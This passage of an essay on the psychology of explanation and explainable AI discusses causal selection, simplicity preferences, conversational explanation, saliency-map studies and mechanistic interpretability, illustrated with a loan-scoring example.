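Even after a contrast narrows the possible causes, several can remain. The psychologist Denis Hilton found more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident. People asked to explain such an accident mention only a few causes.

Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people explain events by selecting conditions that are abnormal against the background knowledge they share with the listener. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people don't mention the oxygen because it is present at every launch. Kirfel and colleagues (2022) found that people prefer to cite abnormal causes when an outcome needs both a normal and an abnormal cause, but prefer normal ones when either would have been enough.

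The applicant's new refusal depended on both her extra debt and her second missed payment. If many applicants owe 10 but few have missed two payments, people would probably mention the missed payments. They might do so even if both were equally common, because missing a payment also breaks a rule. In one experiment Miller describes, two people each took a pen, leaving none for anyone else, but only one was allowed to take pens. Participants rated the rule-breaker's action as more than three times as strong a cause as the other person's. In such cases, people seem to use "cause" to mean something close to "responsible".

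An explanation method could copy this by ranking causes by how rare they are among applicants. That would suit the applicant, who wants to know what was special about her case, but it could hide a fault that affects everyone. The formula includes the product of debt and missed payments for every applicant, just as oxygen is present at every launch. An auditor may well care more about this product than about anything in one person's record, so a method that always plays down normal conditions would be a poor choice for an audit.

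### Why probabilities are a weak explanation

A student who asks why he got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. He wants to know what he did wrong, or at least why the exam was so hard. Similarly, telling an applicant "we refuse 90% of applicants with records like yours" doesn't tell her what in her record counted against her. An explanation should therefore give the causes of the decision and add a frequency only if it helps.

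But whether the rule holds depends on the question. John and Susan Josephson imagine someone drawing a red ball from a bag of red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" doesn't explain why this ball is red, since somebody must have painted it, but it does explain why the person drew a red one. If a regulator asks why the lender refused most of last month's applicants, "most of them had large debts and several missed payments" may be a good answer.

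A likely cause can be a better explanation than a certain one. Investigators knew for certain that there was oxygen in the air when Challenger exploded, but the faulty seals, which they considered a likely cause, explain the explosion better. People judge an explanation partly by whether it is relevant and useful, so a program that always reports the most probable cause may report something everyone already knows.

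### Simplicity and breadth

People tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked participants to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. Disease A causes both symptoms, while B causes only one and C only the other. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose A over the combination of B and C.

This may be good reasoning, because one disease is usually more probable than two. To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo told another 144 people how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The diseases always cause their symptoms, so both explanations predict the evidence equally well. If the diseases also occur independently, Bayes's rule reduces to comparing how common they are:

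P(A | symptoms) / P(B and C | symptoms) = P(A) / (P(B) × P(C))

Two causes are therefore more probable than one whenever P(B) × P(C) is greater than P(A). If 50 aliens have each disease, P(A) is 0.067 and P(B) × P(C) is only 0.0044, so A is 15 times as probable as B and C together. If 50 have A, 268 have B and 280 have C, P(B) × P(C) is 0.357 × 0.373 = 0.133, so B and C together are twice as probable as A.

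If participants had chosen each explanation in proportion to its probability, a third would have chosen A in the second case. Across all eight sets of figures, their choices fitted a bias that multiplied the odds of the simpler explanation by about four, which turns odds of 2 to 1 against A into 2 to 1 in its favour. Even when B and C together were ten times as probable as A, more than a third of participants chose A. Most participants could do the mathematics, since 69% solved a separate problem that required calculating a joint probability. Those who solved it were hardly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. The preference for the simpler explanation weakened in a later experiment in which the information clearly showed that the complex explanation was more probable.

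People also prefer broader explanations, which account for more of what they have observed. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred pregnancy, which explains all three, to a combination of three separate causes. But this preference weakens when part of the evidence is missing. If people know that a patient has one symptom but not whether she has another, they tend to prefer a disease that causes only the first. In the loan example, a broad explanation is that missed payments count against an applicant more when debt is larger, which helps to explain both why the applicant was refused and why her brother was approved.

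### What people count when they judge simplicity

In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo compared two ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: counting all its causes, and counting only the causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose a man is tired and losing weight. He may have developed insomnia and a poor appetite separately, which makes two causes, both unexplained. Or depression may have caused the insomnia and the poor appetite, which makes three causes, with only the depression unexplained.

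In their first experiment, which used invented diseases with this structure, 83% of participants chose the explanation with three causes. In another group, the longer explanation added an earlier cause to a chain without reducing the number of unexplained causes, and 44% chose it. The analysis included only 36 participants, but a second experiment with 291 gave similar results. The second experiment also showed participants how often the diseases occurred together. They still favoured the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, as if they had given it a probability of 69% before seeing any evidence. When the causes formed a chain, they had no clear preference beyond what the frequencies justified.

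XAI methods usually measure simplicity differently than people do. LIME's complexity penalty can count every feature in the surrogate, and limits on rule length or decision tree size work similarly. Suppose the applicant lost her job, so she borrowed more and missed two payments. "You lost your job, so your debt grew and you missed payments" contains one more cause than "your debt and your missed payments", so it would incur a larger penalty. People would probably prefer it, because it leaves only the job loss unexplained. However, the lender's formula has no input for job loss. The longer explanation adds information about how the applicant came to be in this position, but not about how the formula works.

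People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes, however they count them. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) criticize XAI developers for starting from untested assertions such as "an explanation should be simple". *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference for simplicity was strongest when either one or two causes could explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when people chose between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect. For another causal structure, people preferred the more complex explanation.

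Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, note that people often prefer simple explanations because these are generally more probable before any evidence comes in. But people can prefer complex explanations when they think about how well the causes would produce the effects. For example, they judge that a person with two diseases that cause one symptom each is more likely to have both symptoms than a person with one disease that causes both. Zemla and colleagues (2017) also found that people preferred explanations with several causes for everyday questions, such as why China's population was rising despite the one-child policy. An explainable AI method that penalises length by a fixed amount can't adapt to these differences.

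### Explanation as conversation

Hilton divides explaining into two stages, working out what caused an event and then telling somebody about it. Because the second stage is a conversation, he expects it to follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs but no more, be relevant, and be clear.

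People adapt explanations to what their listener knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they were told already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to select unusual causes they thought the listener didn't know about.

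Halpern and Pearl's formal model represents what a listener knows as the set of situations she considers possible. An explanation helps her by ruling some of them out. For example, a loan officer might know the scoring formula and the applicant's income and debt, but not the applicant's payment record. As far as the officer knows, the score could be 20, 10, 0 or lower, so she only needs to hear that the applicant has missed two payments. The applicant knows her own record but not the formula, so she needs to hear how the formula combines her debt and her missed payments.

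Giving people more information than they need can distort their judgment. Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme, apparently because participants assumed the facts mattered. In a later study, this dilution effect disappeared when participants were told that the facts had been selected at random. An applicant who sees a chart of 20 features may likewise assume that they all matter and pay too little attention to the two that decided her case.

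Saying too little can also be a mistake, because people compare an explanation with what they already know. Ruth Byrne showed this in 1989 with conditional statements. Most people who are told "if there was lightning, there was a forest fire" and "there was lightning" infer that there was a fire. Far fewer infer this if they are also told "if there were dry leaves, there was a forest fire", because they realize that lightning may not be enough without dry leaves. Psychologists call this inference suppression.

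Suppose the letter says "we refused you because you missed two payments". The applicant remembers that the lender approved her brother, who had missed five, so she dismisses the letter. She is right that two missed payments aren't always enough for a refusal. If the letter had also mentioned her debt of 10, she could have reconciled the two decisions.

People may also discount one cause when they learn of another. If the lawn is wet, they may credit the sprinkler until they hear that it rained overnight, although both could have contributed. A rejected loan applicant who believes the lender dislikes renters may decide that this was the real reason and ignore what the rejection letter says about her missed payments. The lender can prevent this by adding that the model uses only income, debt and missed payments.

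The rule against saying more than necessary concerns what a particular listener needs. Both additions seem to conflict with it, but someone with a brother like hers needs to hear about the debt. However, a lender writing a standard letter doesn't know about the brother.

### Whether people learn more from explanations they like

There is some reason to expect people to prefer the explanations that teach them most. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that explanations with few unexplained causes help people store and pass on what they need for later predictions and interventions. For example, if a man with insomnia and a poor appetite is depressed, treating the depression may help with both. Contrastive explanations also let people concentrate on what they don't understand.

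However, these preferences can cause errors. In Lombrozo's experiments, people who had committed to a simple but improbable explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. Explaining can cause errors too. Williams and colleagues had people learn to sort items into categories, and asked some of them to explain why each item belonged where it did. Those people became better at classifying items that fitted the pattern but worse at classifying exceptions. Similarly, a loan officer who explains every refusal by missed payments might be quick to predict the next refusal, but wrongly expect a debt-free applicant with ten missed payments to be refused.

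Kulesza and colleagues tested explanations of a song recommender, varying whether they were correct (soundness) and whether they covered all the causes (completeness). People formed the most accurate mental models when explanations had both properties, but these explanations took more effort. Completeness helped more than soundness, and people liked sound but incomplete explanations least. This counts against making explanations as short as possible, and people roughly preferred the explanations they learned most from. But complete but unsound explanations reduced people's trust, and Kulesza and colleagues still advise designers to avoid overwhelming users.

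The experiments on counterfactual explanations in the previous section also showed that satisfaction and accuracy do not always go together. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure a user's satisfaction with an explanation separately from the quality of her mental model. Miller is less cautious in one passage, suggesting that if the aim is to gain people's trust, it may sometimes be better to give them a less likely explanation that they find more convincing. That may suit the lender, but it is hard to justify to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused.

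Preferences are probably most useful for deciding how to present an explanation once its content is settled. If several true answers would let a loan applicant act, the lender can safely give her the one she finds most natural. The lender should still mention her debt, even if she would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

### Explanation as dialogue

In a dialogue, the explainer doesn't have to guess the foil or the listener's background knowledge in advance. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a formal model of these dialogues with opening, exploration and closing stages. To close, the explainer has to find out whether the listener has understood, and Walton suggests testing her with new questions instead of accepting her word for it. He also lets either party stop for practical reasons, since otherwise the listener could prolong the dialogue forever by asking for more explanations.

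Explanations can turn into arguments. If the applicant replies that she never missed a second payment, the lender has to produce evidence that she did, because explaining again how missed payments affect the score won't help. Arioua and Croitoru formalized Walton's model so that a program can switch to an argument when the person challenges a claim and then return to the explanation. The program records what each party has committed to and already understands, which prevents it from arguing in circles.

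Researchers built dialogue systems long before language models, such as Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which explained complex principles through dialogues in ordinary language. Language models have made it much more practical to let people ask questions in their own words. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them as "explanatory partners" that relate a recommendation to the user's professional knowledge and adapt to their background. A nurse whose system recommends a different drug dose might see that the patient's age contributed +0.12 and kidney function +0.15, but Meske and colleagues think she needs to know why the new dose makes clinical sense.

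Meske and colleagues developed ten design principles from existing theory, interviews with and observations of six nursing staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts. This is reasonable evidence about what nursing staff want from an explanation, but it doesn't show that explanations designed this way would help them understand more. Where appropriate, Meske and colleagues would put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm, and they allow a system to work without any XAI method. This is risky because a language model could then justify a recommended dose to a nurse with an excellent medical reason that played no part in the recommendation. They recognize that keeping explanations faithful is an open problem.

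It would be safer for the lender to use the language model only for the conversation and get the facts from the scoring model. When the applicant asks why her colleague got a loan and she didn't, the language model can ask for his details, have a program run the comparison, and put the result into words. If she mentions her brother, it can run his case too and explain that his missed payments lowered his score only a little because he owes just 2. Before finishing, it could follow Walton's advice and ask her whether the lender would still approve her brother if he owed 10. He would score −30, so if she says yes, she hasn't yet understood how debt and missed payments combine.

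## How people interpret an explanation of an AI decision

People usually have some idea of how an AI system decides before they receive an explanation of a decision, and they interpret the explanation in light of that idea. Without other information, they tend to expect the system to decide as they would. A loan officer who would never lend to someone with ten missed payments will probably expect the lender's model to refuse such applicants too, even those without debt. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, call this belief projection and propose a formula for how far an explanation will correct the projected belief.

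### How a saliency map changes a prediction

Yang, Folke and Shafto consider a person who has to guess which of two labels an image classifier gave a photograph. At first she relies on what she sees in the photograph. Then she gets a saliency map. According to their theory, she compares the map with the regions she would have highlighted to justify each label, and shifts towards the label whose regions match it better.

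The theory expresses this with Bayes's rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the classifier's map and c is a label. P(c | x) is the probability she gave the label before seeing the map, and the sum runs over both labels. The remaining term measures how well the map fits the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

The similarity sim compares the classifier's map with the one she would have drawn for c. It is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalization. Someone who got sick from one kind of mushroom will avoid similar-looking kinds, but will worry less the more different a mushroom looks. Shepard found that this decline is roughly exponential, and λ sets how steep it is.

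One photograph in their experiment could be labelled "toaster" or "quill". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and the classifier's map highlights 50 small squares of the photograph. She would have highlighted 50 squares for "toaster", only 10 of them in the map, and 25 for "quill", all of them in the map. Yang, Folke and Shafto use cosine similarity, which for maps like these is the number of shared squares divided by the square root of the product of the two areas. That gives 10/√(50 × 50) = 0.2 for "toaster" and 25/√(50 × 25) = 0.707 for "quill". The calculation below uses λ = 2.

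| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the map | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dissimilarity (1 − sim) | 0.8 | 0.293 |
| exp(−2 × dissimilarity) | 0.202 | 0.557 |
| First row × third row | 0.141 | 0.167 |
| Probability after the map | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The map has narrowly reversed her prediction. The λ in front of the exponential cancels out, as does anything else that affects both labels equally, so only the gap between the two dissimilarities matters. Someone who starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 changes her mind if the gap is larger than ln(7/3)/λ, which is 0.42 here.

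If the classifier relied on the tablecloth, its map would resemble neither of the maps she had in mind, and the formula would leave her prediction at 0.7 for "toaster". But many people would surely take such a strange map as a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Testing the theory

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants chose between the true label and one alternative. When the classifier had been wrong, the alternative was the label it had given. A group of 41 people predicted the classifier's choice without an explanation, and their average answers supplied the starting probabilities. Another 137 people drew the regions they considered important for one of the labels. Yang, Folke and Shafto then used the theory to predict the answers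 of a third group of 46 people, who saw the classifier's saliency maps when predicting its choice.

Without an explanation, people expected the classifier to be right in 73% of cases, but it was right in only 34%. The table shows how often their predictions matched what the classifier did.

| | No explanation | With a saliency map | Theory's prediction for people with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
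| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

Across the 89 photographs, the theory's predictions correlated with people's accuracy at 0.86. Part of this correlation comes from the starting probabilities, since people did much better when the classifier was right, with or without a map. Comparisons with weaker versions of the theory are therefore more informative. One version left out the map. Another compared maps by adding up the differences between individual pixels, which is not how people judge similarity. A third replaced Shepard's declining curve with one that doesn't fall steadily as dissimilarity grows. All three predicted people's answers significantly worse than the full theory. The pixel version came fairly close, while the version without Shepard's curve did about as badly as the one without the map.

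The theory accounted for maps that made people worse at predicting the classifier as well as maps that made them better. People did worse with a map than without one on 33 of the 89 photographs. A designer could use the theory to discard misleading maps before showing them to users, but would first have to get people to draw regions for every photograph. The starting probabilities, the drawings and the final answers came from different groups of people, so the study tested the theory on averages and doesn't show that any individual compares a map with the one they would have drawn.

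### Bayesian teaching

The saliency maps in this experiment came from Bayesian teaching, a method that models explanation as teaching. A teacher has a conclusion in mind, estimates how each possible set of examples would change a learner's beliefs, and favours the sets most likely to lead the learner to that conclusion.

Suppose the refused loan applicant gives a probability of 0.7 to the idea that the lender refuses everyone with two or more missed payments, and 0.3 to the idea that missed payments count for more when debt is larger. The lender could tell her about another refused applicant, with the same income and debt as hers and three missed payments. Both ideas predict that refusal, so she would learn nothing. Or it could use her brother, whom it approved despite five missed payments because he owes only 2. If she thinks his approval had a 5% chance under the first idea and a 95% chance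 under the second, the probability of the second rises to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

A teacher would therefore choose the brother. The choice depends on what she believed beforehand, so the lender would have to ask her or make a good guess.

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used a slightly altered copy of the classifier to stand in for the human learner. For each photograph, they searched a million combinations of four example images, two for each label, for sets that would give this learner at least an 80% chance of choosing the classifier's label. They applied the same idea to pixels by covering the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaging the masks into a saliency map, with more weight on those that left the classifier likely to give that label. Both methods are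 meant to give people a correct belief about the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong about the photograph. In one trial, the classifier had labelled a barn as a flagpole, so the best examples were those that made "flagpole" seem likely. The saliency map helped by giving more weight to the weathervane than to the building.

In an experiment, 631 people each predicted a classifier's labels for 150 photographs, 100 of which the classifier had mislabeled. The table compares people who saw helpful examples and saliency maps with people who saw neither.

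| Labels people predicted correctly | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall improvement depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it made mistakes on only one photograph in ten and people's success rates stayed the same, the explanations would lower people's overall accuracy from about 80% to 75%. They would raise it only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36% of the time. Below that rate, they could still be worth having if missing a mistake is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

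People may also have become more suspicious without getting much better at recognizing mistakes. The explanations raised people's odds of predicting a mistake by 63% when there was one and by about 55% when there wasn't. The maps in the 2022 study seem to have had a more selective effect, since accuracy rose by 14 points on the classifier's mistakes and fell by only 3 on its correct labels.

Saliency maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes. Compared with random examples, helpful examples improved predictions only when the classifier was right, so they did little in cases where people go wrong by projecting their own opinions onto the classifier. The helpful examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier, because people who can't tell the breeds apart have no firm opinion to project and can base their predictions on the examples.

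### The causes people look for

People also draw on their own way of thinking to fill in what an explanation leaves out. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, identify these gaps using research on how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that hit a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump and left the road. People look for four things in such a story:

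- an internal representation, which is how the car's software classified the sign
- the causes of that representation, here the sign, the camera and the debris
- external causes, such as the bump, which affected the outcome without affecting the representation
- a contrast case, such as the same drive last week with a clean camera.

Jacovi and colleagues then examine what common explanation methods provide.

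| Method | What it provides | What it leaves out | How a reader could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | A contrast case | The representation and its causes | She sees a tiger offered as the reason for calling a cat a carnivore, and assumes that stripes matter |
| Feature attribution | Causes of the representation | The representation, and often the contrast case | She sees "Mexican" highlighted in a restaurant review and can't tell whether the country or the type of food mattered |
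| Concept attribution | The representation | Its causes, and often the contrast case | She learns that a network detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat, but it had mistaken blades of grass for them |
| Written rationale | The representation | Its causes and the contrast case | She makes the same mistake about the whiskers |

These methods explain only the AI component, so none of them covers external causes. If the lender had run out of money to lend that month, an explanation of the applicant's score would not help her understand why she didn't get a loan.

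The analysis fits well with the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto. A saliency map shows which regions influenced the classifier but not how it represented them. When a person asks herself where she would have looked for a quill, she supplies the missing representation from her own experience. Jacovi and colleagues did not test the analysis on users, so it shows where misunderstandings could arise but not how often they do.

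Jacovi and colleagues' standard for a successful explanation is more debatable. They count an explanation as successful if it gives the person a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations don't contradict. They regard faithfulness as useful for this but not necessary. The refused applicant's rule about missed payments was coherent in this sense, since all her trials on the lender's form confirmed it, but it still led her to give her brother bad advice. They accept that coherence depends on how hard people look for contradictions, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. They also want people to be able to question a system repeatedly and revise their mental model when it fails. But someone has to suggest the right questions, because the applicant had no reason to try a different debt figure on the form.

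### Explanations built from users' own reasoning

If people compare explanations with their own, designers could find out how users reason and write explanations to match. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* applies this idea to fake product reviews. The researchers interviewed ten people who were judging whether reviews were genuine. They trusted short reviews in plain words that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long, polished ones that kept urging people to buy. The researchers put these cues into a prompt that asked ChatGPT to label a review, then state which cues the review contained, how people would interpret them and why they supported the label. A second prompt turned the result into a short explanation for shoppers. One explanation described a review as fake partly because its writer had bought the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter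 and a birthday gift for a son.

In a survey, 166 people compared these explanations with versions of the reviews in which colours marked the most influential words. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, the average ratings were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for low mental effort. Ratings of understandability and satisfaction correlated at 0.99, so the survey may have measured little more than one general preference.

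The survey doesn't show that people understood either system. The coloured words explained a different classifier, and nobody checked whether ChatGPT's explanations reflected how it had chosen its labels. The researchers wrote the first prompt to match users' reasoning rather than the classifier's, and in the second they requested a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". ChatGPT had also labelled all the test reviews correctly, so participants had no chance to catch a mistake.

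An explanation built from a person's own cues will closely resemble the one they would have given for whichever label it supports. The theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto therefore suggests that it should be persuasive even when the label is wrong, which is worrying because people are already bad at anticipating a system's mistakes. Users' cues can also be unreliable. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but changed their mind after seeing how the system classified some.

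The study used people's mental models to decide what to say in an explanation. A designer could instead use interviews to find out where those models differ from what the system does, and write the explanation to correct them. If most applicants believed that two missed payments always lead to a refusal, for example, the lender's letter should explain how debt changes the effect of missed payments.

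### When it helps to treat a system as a person

People readily attribute thoughts to machines. In a 1944 experiment cited by Jacovi and colleagues, people described simple moving shapes as if they were behaving like humans. Jacovi and colleagues also describe a more recent study in which people with and without computer science training attributed human-like thinking to an AI system, more so when the explanations were in ordinary language.

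This habit is often useful. Someone who thinks the self-driving car misread a sign can correctly predict that it would have slowed down with a clean camera, without knowing anything about image processing. Projection also works well for a classifier trained on labels that people supplied, as long as the classifier is right. Participants in the 2021 experiment predicted 85% of its correct labels without any explanation, and they tended to find the same categories difficult as it did. This is a problem for tests of understanding that ask people to predict a system's output, because a person could do well just by giving her own answers if the system makes few mistakes on the test.

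Projection misleads people when a system reaches its answers in a way that no person would. In the 2021 experiment, people did better on familiar categories when the classifier was right and worse when it was wrong, so projection misled them most where they were most sure of the answer themselves. Saliency maps weakened this pattern, but fluent explanations from a language model could strengthen it. When Claude described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one, it gave the explanation most people would have given, so they had little reason to doubt it.

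Readers may also treat an explanation of a prediction as expert advice about the world. A careers adviser who tells a client she would earn more with a master's degree presumably thinks the degree raises salaries, but a model that predicts salaries may only have learned a correlation. In two experiments, *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* found that people believed more strongly that a factor causes higher salaries after seeing a counterfactual explanation than after seeing only the prediction. Their beliefs about how well the factor predicts salaries did not change in the same way. The experiments suggest that designers may be able to prevent this effect.

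Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with people's tendency to see a mind in a machine. Designers can adapt the system to what people expect, tell them accurately what it can do, or describe the mechanism so plainly that nobody thinks of a mind, as in an explanation of how a plane flies. The last is feasible for the lender because its model is simple. If the letter says that the applicant's record suggests she is unreliable, she will expect the lender to refuse anyone with a record like hers. She can work out why her brother got a loan if the letter instead explains that each missed payment loses her one point for every thousand she owes.

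## Explaining a network by its internal mechanisms

An engineer explains how a plane flies by describing its parts and what each one does. Around 2000, a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists argued that biologists explain most things this way. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for a neural network's internal components and what they do, aims at the same kind of explanation, so the new mechanists' work offers a way to judge it.

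### Parts, activities and organization

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a certain change. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across the gap between them, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organization includes the order in which the parts act and where they are, since the molecules would not reach the second cell if it were too far away.

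A full description of a mechanism has no gaps. If biologists know that A leads to B and B leads to C, but can't say what activity turns B into C, part of the explanation is missing. This standard is stricter than that of interventionism, on which knowing how C depends on A already explains something. Machamer and colleagues consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its parts, inputs, outputs and changes of state.

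The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) contrasts organization with aggregation, in which a property of the whole is the sum of the properties of its parts. The loan surrogate I − 4D − 10M + 20 treats an applicant's record as an aggregate, because each feature adds or subtracts its own amount. Debt and missed payments interact in the lender's formula, s = I − 2D − D·M, so it does not treat the record as an aggregate.

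Suppose a small neural network has learned the lender's formula exactly. One unit represents the applicant's debt and another represents her missed payments. A third unit, P, multiplies the two, and a final unit computes the score by subtracting P and twice the debt from her income. This description covers the network's parts, their activities and their organization, so it is a mechanistic explanation of the score.

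### Testing whether a part belongs

Researchers need a way to find out which units matter in a real network. Carl Craver later proposed a test in which researchers change a part to see whether the behaviour of the whole changes, then change the behaviour of the whole to see whether the part changes. For example, to find out whether a brain region helps rats find their way, a neuroscientist could damage it and see whether the rats get lost, then send healthy rats through a maze and record whether the region becomes more active.

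Researchers can make much more precise changes to a neural network. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and let the network finish the calculation. The table shows this for the refused applicant and her brother, who both have an income of 40.

| Run | Debt | Missed payments | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
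| Her brother | 2 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| The applicant, with her brother's P | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The applicant, with her brother's missed payments | 10 | 5 | 50 | −30 |

Replacing her P with her brother's raises her score to 10, which is enough for approval, so P affects the decision. Replacing her missed payments with his lowers her score to −30. If P simply counted missed payments, substituting his P would have lowered her score too.

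Patching covers the first half of Craver's test. For the second half, researchers vary the applicants and observe P, which should stay at zero for anyone without debt. The second half isn't enough on its own, because a unit might track missed payments perfectly without affecting the rest of the network.

Patching can also miss a part that matters. Someone with a debt of 20 and one missed payment has a P of 20, as the applicant does, so copying that value into her run changes nothing. Choosing the second run is much like choosing a foil, so researchers should try several.

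### A curve-detecting circuit, step by step

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah and colleagues explained a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. It formed during training, and the network's designers didn't plan it.

1. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to label the neurons and sort them into families, such as neurons for lines, curves or colour contrasts.
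2. They started from the neurons that seemed to detect curves and followed their connections back to the input. Simple edge filters fed into rough lines, which fed into lines and early curves, which fed into curves.
3. They checked that the curve neurons also responded to curves in natural images.
4. The neurons might still have been detecting a few particular curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers showed them artificial curves, and found that changes of colour and fill made no difference.
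5. One of them set the weights of a new network by hand, using only what they had learned about the circuit. Its responses to the same images were very similar to those of InceptionV1.

Kästner and Crook consider the last step a severe test, meaning that a false explanation would probably have failed it. It is better evidence than a set of suggestive pictures. Two networks can give similar responses for different reasons, but the researchers had also traced the connections in the original. However, the explanation covers only curves, so someone who wants to know why InceptionV1 mistook one breed of dog for another would still have to study most of the network.

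### Who needs to look inside

The neuroscientist David Marr held that scientists can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) matches these questions to the people involved with an AI system, also using a loan model as his example.

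| Question | Who mainly asks it | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | The clerk who enters the data | Which output follows from which inputs |
| Why does it do that? | The official who makes the decision, the examiner, the applicant, and past customers whose data trained the model | The pattern among real borrowers that the model tracks |
| How does it do it? | The software developer | The steps between input and output |
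| Where does it do it? | The hardware engineer | The physical components that carry out the steps |

Only the last two questions require looking inside the network. Answering "why" requires looking at the world the model learned from. Zednik illustrates this with a probably apocryphal story about a network that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but was classifying the weather, because only the friendly tanks appeared in sunshine. As with the watermarked horse photographs, a map of the pixels the network relied on would have revealed this without studying its inner steps.

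Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues addressed a "how" question by studying networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could work out each bracket separately, in which case it should hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, flipping signs as needed, and hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. The researchers used a second network to read such values from the first network's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. But as Zednik points out, this technique gives researchers no clear way to change what the network does, so it covers only the second half of Craver's test.

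Zednik assigns applicants the "why" question partly because their data belong to them, while the methods of processing the data belong to the company. But ownership doesn't settle what applicants need to know. The refused applicant wants to know how much debt to pay off, which is a "what" question. Learning that the model tracks a link between debt, missed payments and default wouldn't tell her the amount.

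Kästner and Crook think XAI has concentrated too much on choosing methods to suit each person and context. They call this strategy "divide and conquer" and argue that nobody can anticipate a system's failures in new conditions without also understanding how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When people stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons explain the mistake and make similar mistakes easy to predict.

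A tester who happened to photograph labelled fruit could have found the problem without looking inside the network. But testers can't try everything, and they can use the neurons to decide what to try. Similarly, the loan network might have learned to multiply correctly only for debts up to 30, and to treat every larger debt as 30. If no past borrower owed more than that, tests on past borrowers would not reveal the problem, but a researcher who examined P might see the cap.

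Kästner and Crook answer several objections. One is that large models are too complex, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which often recur, and that an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter. Another objection is that biologists, whose methods they recommend, still don't understand the brain. They reply that researchers know every connection in an artificial network and can run any experiment on it. A third is that developers release models faster than anyone can study them. They reply that findings from one model may carry over to the next, and that a requirement that slows developers down would give politicians time to react.

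The first reply slightly weakens their case. If partial explanations are enough, mechanistic interpretability differs from divide and conquer less than they suggest. But if we must understand the whole system, explaining one circuit in an image classifier is only a very small start.

### Choosing between rival explanations

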